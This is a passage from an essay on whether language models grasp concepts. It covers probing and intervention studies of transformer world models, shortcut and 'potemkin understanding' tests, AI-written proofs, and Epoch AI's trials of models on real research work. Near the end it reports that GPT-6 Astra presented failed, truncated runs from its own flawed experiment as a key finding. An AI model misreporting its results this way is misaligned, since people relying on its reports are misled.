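Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal states of the random-wandering network and reached a different conclusion. They computed a vector for each intersection by averaging the network's states whenever the taxi was there. These vectors identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new rides.

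They then tested whether the network used these vectors. In each test, the taxi was at an intersection X, one turn from its destination. The researchers edited the network's state h as if the taxi were at another intersection, T, from which a different turn would reach the same destination:

h ← h + 1.5 × (vector for T) − 1.5 × (vector for X)

In 200 tests, the network chose the right turn from T 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when Beckmann and colleagues used vectors for random intersections. They also found a "goal compass", an internal state that tracks the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

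The strange map that Vafa and colleagues drew came mostly from a network that sometimes got the taxi's location wrong. The vectors for more than 4,500 intersections overlap in a small part of the network's internal space, so when the signal for the taxi's location is weak, the network can confuse one intersection with another. These errors are often harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar vectors. They cause trouble mainly when the taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its destination, which almost never happened in the training routes.

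When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct location after every turn, the success rate with detours rose from 63% to 72%, and the score for treating the same place consistently rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support their explanation, though the network still made mistakes. A driver with an accurate map will also give bad directions if she loses track of where she is, and someone who heard only the directions might think the map was wrong.

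The other two networks did have poor maps. The same method reliably identified only 13% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained on nearly shortest routes. Both had learned a goal compass, which is useful on shortest routes because those routes mostly head toward the destination. Both networks predicted turns almost perfectly on ordinary trips without a reliable map of the city, so they are a clear counterexample to the first step of the argument.

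Random wandering probably produced a better map because the taxi could go anywhere, so the network had to learn which turns were legal even in places an efficient driver would avoid. But this network also trained on about three times as many routes as the one given nearly shortest routes, which may have helped. The training task matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks that learn to predict their own next inner state as well as the next token. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, a probe could recover 95% of streets with this extra task and 82% without it.

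### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In a 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that could predict orbits had also learned the force Newton used to explain Kepler's ellipses. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999.

To see what it had learned, they trained it further on a few examples of the force on a planet. According to Newton, the force F depends on the two masses and the distance r between them:

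F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The network predicted forces elsewhere poorly, although a network that already used Newton's law should have needed little help to predict them well. When the researchers used a program to find the formula that best fitted these predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

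In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so at the start of training the network had no information about which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues gave their networks coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small random errors during training, which made the networks better at recovering from their own mistakes.

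They also varied how many past positions a network could use. Newton's law makes two positions enough to predict the next one. If a planet is at r₀ and then at r₁, and the time between observations is a short interval Δt, its next position is approximately

r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ + a × Δt²

The first part, 2r₁ − r₀, is where the planet would go if it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed. The acceleration a is the force divided by the planet's mass, and it bends the path toward the sun. Computing the force therefore helps a network that is given only two positions predict the next one. With a hundred positions, the network can instead fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue the curve.

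The probes found this pattern. When the networks were given two positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 but the shape of the ellipse with only about 0.9. With a hundred positions, the results were roughly reversed. Networks given more positions also predicted orbits better, because a fitted ellipse is less sensitive to errors in any one position. Liu and colleagues used probes without interventions, so their results show which quantities the networks had computed but not that the predictions depended on them.

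In this experiment, the better predictor was the one without the deeper explanation. It still had some model of the world, since Kepler's ellipses correctly describe how a single planet moves. But the ellipses don't explain why the planet moves that way, and they would be little use if another star passed close by. A network could keep getting better at predicting familiar orbits without discovering the force that would let it handle this case.

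### Grades of understanding

If training can produce anything from a crude guide to a working model of the world, asking whether prediction requires understanding may be too simple. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from the idea that understanding means grasping connections, and distinguishes three kinds of understanding by what a network's mechanisms connect.

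| Kind of understanding | What the network connects | Example with a flight |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | "My flight" and a booking code refer to one flight |
| State of the world | Things with the facts about them, including changes | The user has rebooked, so the old landing time no longer applies |
| Principled | Many facts, through one rule | A rule about time zones gives the local landing time of any flight |

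Their main example of conceptual understanding is a feature that Anthropic researchers found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active for different descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and for pictures of it. It was strongest only for the bridge itself, so it wasn't just a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This absurd answer showed that the feature affected what the model wrote.

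Othello-GPT's inner board is of the second kind, since it changes as the game goes on. For the third, Beckmann and Queloz point to "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, often suddenly, starts to get new examples right. Researchers have studied this with clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network can store each sum separately, or it can treat the numbers as rotations around a circle and add the angles, which works for sums it has never seen. The change usually makes the network simpler by some measures, and in this case the general rule is also the simpler solution, so training may eventually favour it over a collection of shortcuts.

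All three grades are forms of functional understanding, so they leave open whether understanding also requires experience. A sceptic can also question how well researchers identify the features, because the tools that separate them sometimes split one idea into several or pick up statistical accidents. Interventions reduce this worry, but researchers have used them to study only a small fraction of what large models do.

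Beckmann and Queloz also emphasise that advanced mechanisms do not replace simpler ones. A language model can contain memorised passages, counts of common phrases and rules of thumb alongside a map or a general rule, and it may use several at once. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" as well as the path through Texas, so both a shortcut and an inference contributed to the correct answer.

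## Telling mastery of a concept from imitation

In the Dallas example, researchers could not tell from the answer alone how the model had reached it. Right answers, like useful replies, are good evidence that a system has a concept only if it would be unlikely to give them without the concept. Suppose a model has a shortcut that gives the right answer to 90% of ordinary questions. It has a 35% chance of getting ten out of ten, so a perfect score multiplies the odds that the model has the concept by less than three, even if having the concept guarantees success. If the shortcut doesn't help and the model has to guess on ten yes-or-no questions, its chance of a perfect score is 1 in 1,024, and a perfect score multiplies the odds by about a thousand. The best questions are ones the shortcut gets wrong, but to write them, researchers first have to work out what the shortcut might be.

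### Who paid whom

"The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge." A program can reach this conclusion by working out who paid whom, or just by checking that every word of the second sentence appears in the first. "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words but doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge, so only a program that works out who paid whom gets both cases right.

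McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used pairs like these to look for three shortcuts.

| Shortcut: the second sentence follows if | First sentence | Second sentence (does not follow) |
|---|---|---|
| all its words appear in the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| it is an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
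| it is a complete clause within the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Such shortcuts usually gave the right answer on the standard training data. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs in which the first sentence contained all the words of the second. The second sentence followed from the first in 2,158 pairs and did not in 261, so a program that always answered that it followed would be right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, only the first sentence contained a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A program could handle those with another shortcut and be right 95% of the time.

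The researchers generated 30,000 new pairs, half of which the shortcuts would get right and half wrong. They tested four systems that had scored well on the standard test, including BERT, the transformer that Google began to use in Search that year. All four output "yes" almost every time, so they were nearly perfect where yes was correct but mostly scored below 10% where it was not. BERT scored 0% on pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge." Guessing would have scored about 50%, so BERT was consistently following a wrong rule.

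The results improved when McCoy and colleagues added similar pairs to the training data. The third shortcut makes the logical error of treating "if P, then Q" as a reason to believe P. In late 2026, newer AI systems write proofs that a computer checks step by step, and the checker would reject any proof that relied on this error. It would be surprising if the same systems still made it with sentences about artists and actors.

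### Why an exam can fail

Researchers can test for a shortcut they have thought of, but a language model may have others that no person would use. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this undermines the use of human exams to test models. An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject, but it works for people because they misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make that mistake in the definition and in every haiku they write, so one question is enough to find it.

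Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that assigns 1 to every definition or example it counts as valid and 0 to every other. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of all interpretations that people have. A keystone is a set of questions S, as small as possible, such that for every f in F_h,

if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers all the questions in S correctly must therefore have the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers them all correctly but its interpretation still differs from f\*. The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

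| Interpretation of "haiku" | States the 5-7-5 rule | Accepts a 5-7-5 poem | Accepts a 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | No |
| A person's misunderstanding | No | No | Yes |
| Potemkin understanding | Yes | Yes | Yes |

It follows that a human exam is a valid test for models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models can have, is the same as F_h. Mancoridis and colleagues also write that exams are valid *only* if models misunderstand concepts as people do, which is too strong. No person would think a haiku has lines of 40, 7 and 5 syllables, but if a model did, the question about the rule would still expose the mistake. An exam is valid as long as it exposes every wrong interpretation a model could have. But nobody knows what F_l contains, so nobody can be sure that an exam does this.

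### Defining a concept and applying it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques such as slant rhyme, nine came from game theory, and 11 were psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy (persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it). The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time.

If a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task. It had to judge whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example under certain constraints, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. GPT-4o, for example, explained correctly that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

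The researchers also measured incoherence, or how often a model's answers about a concept contradict each other. They asked nine models, including the original seven, to write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model whether each example was genuine. They counted a contradiction if, for instance, a model generated text as an example of a slant rhyme and later classified it as not one.

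Another test began with a question from a standard exam. If the model answered correctly, it wrote five more questions about the same concept, answered them and graded its own answers. It also wrote subtly wrong answers and graded those. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a model that misgrades an answer has misunderstood something, either when answering or when grading.

They doubled some of their error rates so that guessing would score 1. Their rate of 0.55 for judging examples therefore means the models misjudged 27.5% of them. The table gives all the results as ordinary percentages.

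| Model | Misjudged examples | Failed to produce one | Failed to edit one | Contradicted itself about its own examples | Misgraded its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% | 41% |
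| Gemini 2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% | 43% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% | 41% |
| All models tested | 27.5% | 40% | 40% | 11% | 31% |

The models define concepts much better than they apply them, which is evidence against crediting them with a concept because they can define it. Mancoridis and colleagues' explanation, that the models' concepts are incoherent as well as wrong, is less secure. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself about only 2% of its own examples but still failed more than half of the editing tasks, so this kind of incoherence can't explain most of its failures. The models also rank differently in the last two columns. Claude 3.5 contradicted itself about its own examples far more often than Gemini 2.0 did, but misgraded its own answers far less often. If both columns measured how coherent a model's concepts are, the rankings should be similar.

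Some of the errors may not come from misunderstanding the concept. DeepSeek-R1 misjudged 9% of the examples from game theory, where a table of payoffs determines the answer, but 41% of those about psychological biases. For the biases, the correct answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists on whether a Reddit post showed a bias such as naive cynicism. A model could understand the concept and still disagree with the majority about a post.

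Other tasks required more than understanding the concept. A model might have to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better unless someone else does worse. Many people who understand Pareto optimality would need several attempts. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how people do on these tasks. They relied on selected examples of mistakes they thought someone who understood the concept wouldn't make.

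One of their examples of a misgraded answer shows a mistake that a person might also make. Claude had correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents, but not grandparents, are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people, where the father of one and the mother of the other had grandfathers who were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins" but graded the answer as wrong. Plenty of people who know what a second cousin is would have to draw a family tree to get this right.

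All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so we can't use the percentages to judge the models of late 2026. The basic test is still good because it's easy to repeat with any concept that has a clear definition and examples that a computer or an expert can check.

### When the likely answer wins

Another way to look for imitation is to vary how probable the right answer is as a piece of text. McCoy and colleagues did this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). "Autoregression" means predicting each token from the ones before it. In one task, a model had to swap each article with the word before it, so that "She distributed items the around room the" becomes "She distributed the items around the room". Someone who understands this rule can also apply it to a jumble of words.

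GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better when the answer was a likely sentence. The same was true when they translated sentences from Pig Latin, a children's code that moves the start of each word to its end. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar result for a simple cipher. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence but only 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words. The pattern held for a range of models and tasks.

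Bayes' rule explains how this can happen. Suppose a cipher replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet, so "noon" becomes "oppo" and "moon" becomes "nppo". The model receives "See you at nppo" and has to choose between the two words:

P(word | code) ∝ P(word) × P(code | word)

The first factor on the right is how likely the word is after "See you at", and the second is how well the code fits the word. If the model decodes letters unreliably, it might give "nppo" a fit of 0.9 with "moon" and 0.05 with "noon". But "noon" is perhaps 100 times as likely after "See you at". The odds in favour of "noon" are then 100 × 0.05 ÷ 0.9, or about 5.6 to 1, so the model wrongly answers "noon". If more reliable decoding reduced the fit with "noon" to 0.0001, the odds would be 90 to 1 in favour of "moon".

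The effect of probability therefore shows how unreliable a model's decoding is, not whether it can decode at all. A system that could only guess likely sentences would almost never produce the right jumble of words, so even 13% suggests that GPT-4 had learned something of the cipher. People also rely on likely words when the evidence is poor. Someone reading a smudged note that says "See you at moon" will probably take the last word as "noon". But GPT-4's message was perfectly legible, and a careful person would have decoded it letter by letter.

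### Competence and performance

Defenders of language models can draw on linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Most people are baffled by "The boy the man the girl saw chased fled", but they can work it out with a pencil, using grammar they already know. They fail at first because their memory is limited.

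Something similar may have happened with BERT. McCoy and colleagues cite evidence that the same version of BERT was good at choosing verb forms that agree with their subjects. To do that, a model has to distinguish subjects from objects at least roughly. BERT's score of 0% on "The judge called the lawyer" is therefore poor evidence that it couldn't represent who called whom. McCoy and colleagues blame the failure largely on the training data, in which that information was seldom needed.

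This reply can excuse any failure, so it is convincing only if there is separate evidence of the competence. One way to get that evidence is to give the model help that doesn't contain the concept, such as more time or space to write out its working. If a model that failed to decode "nppo" succeeds when it writes down one letter at a time, it probably had the rule already, but it probably didn't if it succeeds only after someone explains the cipher again.

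The definition of potemkin understanding makes no such distinction. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, a model doesn't understand a concept if its interpretation differs from f\* for even one string. By that standard no person understands a concept either, because everyone sometimes misapplies concepts. Their framework avoids this result for people because F_h contains people's interpretations of a concept but not their slips, whereas they judge models by their answers, slips included.

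People, too, can often define concepts they can't apply. As Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge, a student can recite the quadratic formula without knowing how to use it on an equation. They therefore tried a stricter test, in which a model had to define a concept and judge several examples correctly. Passing this test made a model only modestly more likely to judge ten further examples correctly. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, since someone who judges 95% of examples correctly will meet it only 60% of the time.

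Another objection is that strange mistakes don't have to mean a missing concept. Mancoridis and colleagues consider GPT-4o's answers about ABAB rhymes impossible to reconcile with any human understanding of the concept. They may be right, but people make mistakes that would look just as odd to another kind of mind. In a well-known illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines seem different in length, even to someone who has measured them, yet nobody concludes that people lack the concept of length. Turing accepted that a machine might think in a way very different from ours. Even so, a model that can't produce a rhyme, for whatever reason, has less mastery of rhyme than one that can.

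### Proofs nobody had written

By late 2026, AI systems had passed tests that are much harder to pass without the relevant concepts. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports. The conjecture concerns two ways of calculating a number from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in its top row and c and d below them,

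determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger tables, both are sums of products that take one number from each row and column, but the determinant subtracts some of the products. A ten-by-ten table has 3,628,800 of them. There are fast ways to compute a determinant without calculating every product, and the conjecture states that addition and multiplication alone offer no comparable way to compute a permanent. As Computational Complexity explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that an n-by-n permanent requires at least

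2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

operations for large n, where c is a positive constant. A fast method would need no more than about n^k operations for some fixed k, which is the same as 2^(k × log n). The exponent in Anthropic's bound is larger than this as soon as log n exceeds (k/c)³, so for big enough tables the permanent defeats every fast method.

Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the systems had no finished proof to retrieve. They also couldn't have succeeded by merely imitating the look of mathematics, because the proof checker Lean has verified versions of both proofs. Luck isn't a plausible explanation either. Even a proof with only 100 steps and ten options for each would have 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, too many for a computer to find the proof by trying steps at random and using Lean to catch mistakes.

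A critic could still say that the systems imitated the methods in thousands of published proofs. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, thinks both proofs first compress something and then use diagonalization, an old technique for constructing an object that differs from every item on a list. But human mathematicians also reuse old techniques, and a large part of what people mean by mastery in mathematics is knowing which technique fits a new problem and how to adapt it. In the same week, three computer scientists published a faster method for a classic problem about networks and wrote that its main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra. They checked the ideas and simplified the presentation.

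The standard method of multiplying two n-by-n tables takes about n³ steps. In November, OpenAI's AI proved that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4, settling a question researchers had worked on since the late 1960s. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that many of them were extremely confident the exponent was 2. A system that repeated the most common opinion in its training text would probably have given that answer too.

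These results make "stochastic parrot" a poor description of such systems, at least in mathematics. Aaronson used the phrase ironically in the title of *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which reports a proof by Anthropic models in 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

### What the proofs leave open

A proof doesn't show how many failed attempts came before it. If a system finds a valid proof once in a thousand attempts, Lean can identify the valid one, and readers see only that one. This hardly weakens the case against retrieval, because chance would succeed far less often than once in a thousand attempts. But a proof is better evidence of what a system can do at its best than of how reliably it applies a concept.

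A correct proof also doesn't show that its author can explain it. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in it. She also found that the paper's citations were often irrelevant and that it was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, according to Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*. The poor writing counts against the system on an account like Strevens's, which ties understanding to explanation. However, when Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model what one part of the proof established, it put together an answer from claims scattered through the paper. The paper is therefore better evidence of poor writing than of an inability to explain.

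Mathematics is also unusually well suited to a system that learned from text, because a definition in Lean contains everything needed to use the concept correctly. No definition of "meeting" is enough to decide whether three people on a park bench are holding one. Mastering the permanent is therefore weak evidence that a system has mastered everyday concepts, and it isn't evidence either way about whether the system experiences anything.

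### Work that no computer can check

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own everyday work, such as planning research and designing charts. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements for Epoch's staff. In November, Hong (2026) tested the new versions and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard for employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

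One mistake from the October round resembles a potemkin. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Astra could presumably have explained what a flawed experiment is, but it didn't recognise one in its own work.

People who are new to research often make the same mistake, and nobody would say that they have no concept of an experiment. Epoch's standard also covers much more than concepts. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered chart, but a new employee who understood every number in it might have done the same. So the failed tasks don't show that the models don't understand what they are working on.

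Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Checking may partly explain why these results differ from the proofs. Lean rejects a faulty step at once, so a system can try again until the proof works. Astra's experiment had no such check, so Astra had to notice the problem itself. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, similarly considers Fable 5.2 close to expert level at most intellectual work on a computer, but with gaps that are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors.

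Researchers could learn more about Astra's mistake by giving it someone else's experiment with the same flaw. If Astra noticed that the limit was too low, it would have the concept but have failed to apply it to its own work. If it missed the flaw there too, and in experiments on other subjects, the case that it lacked the concept would be much stronger.
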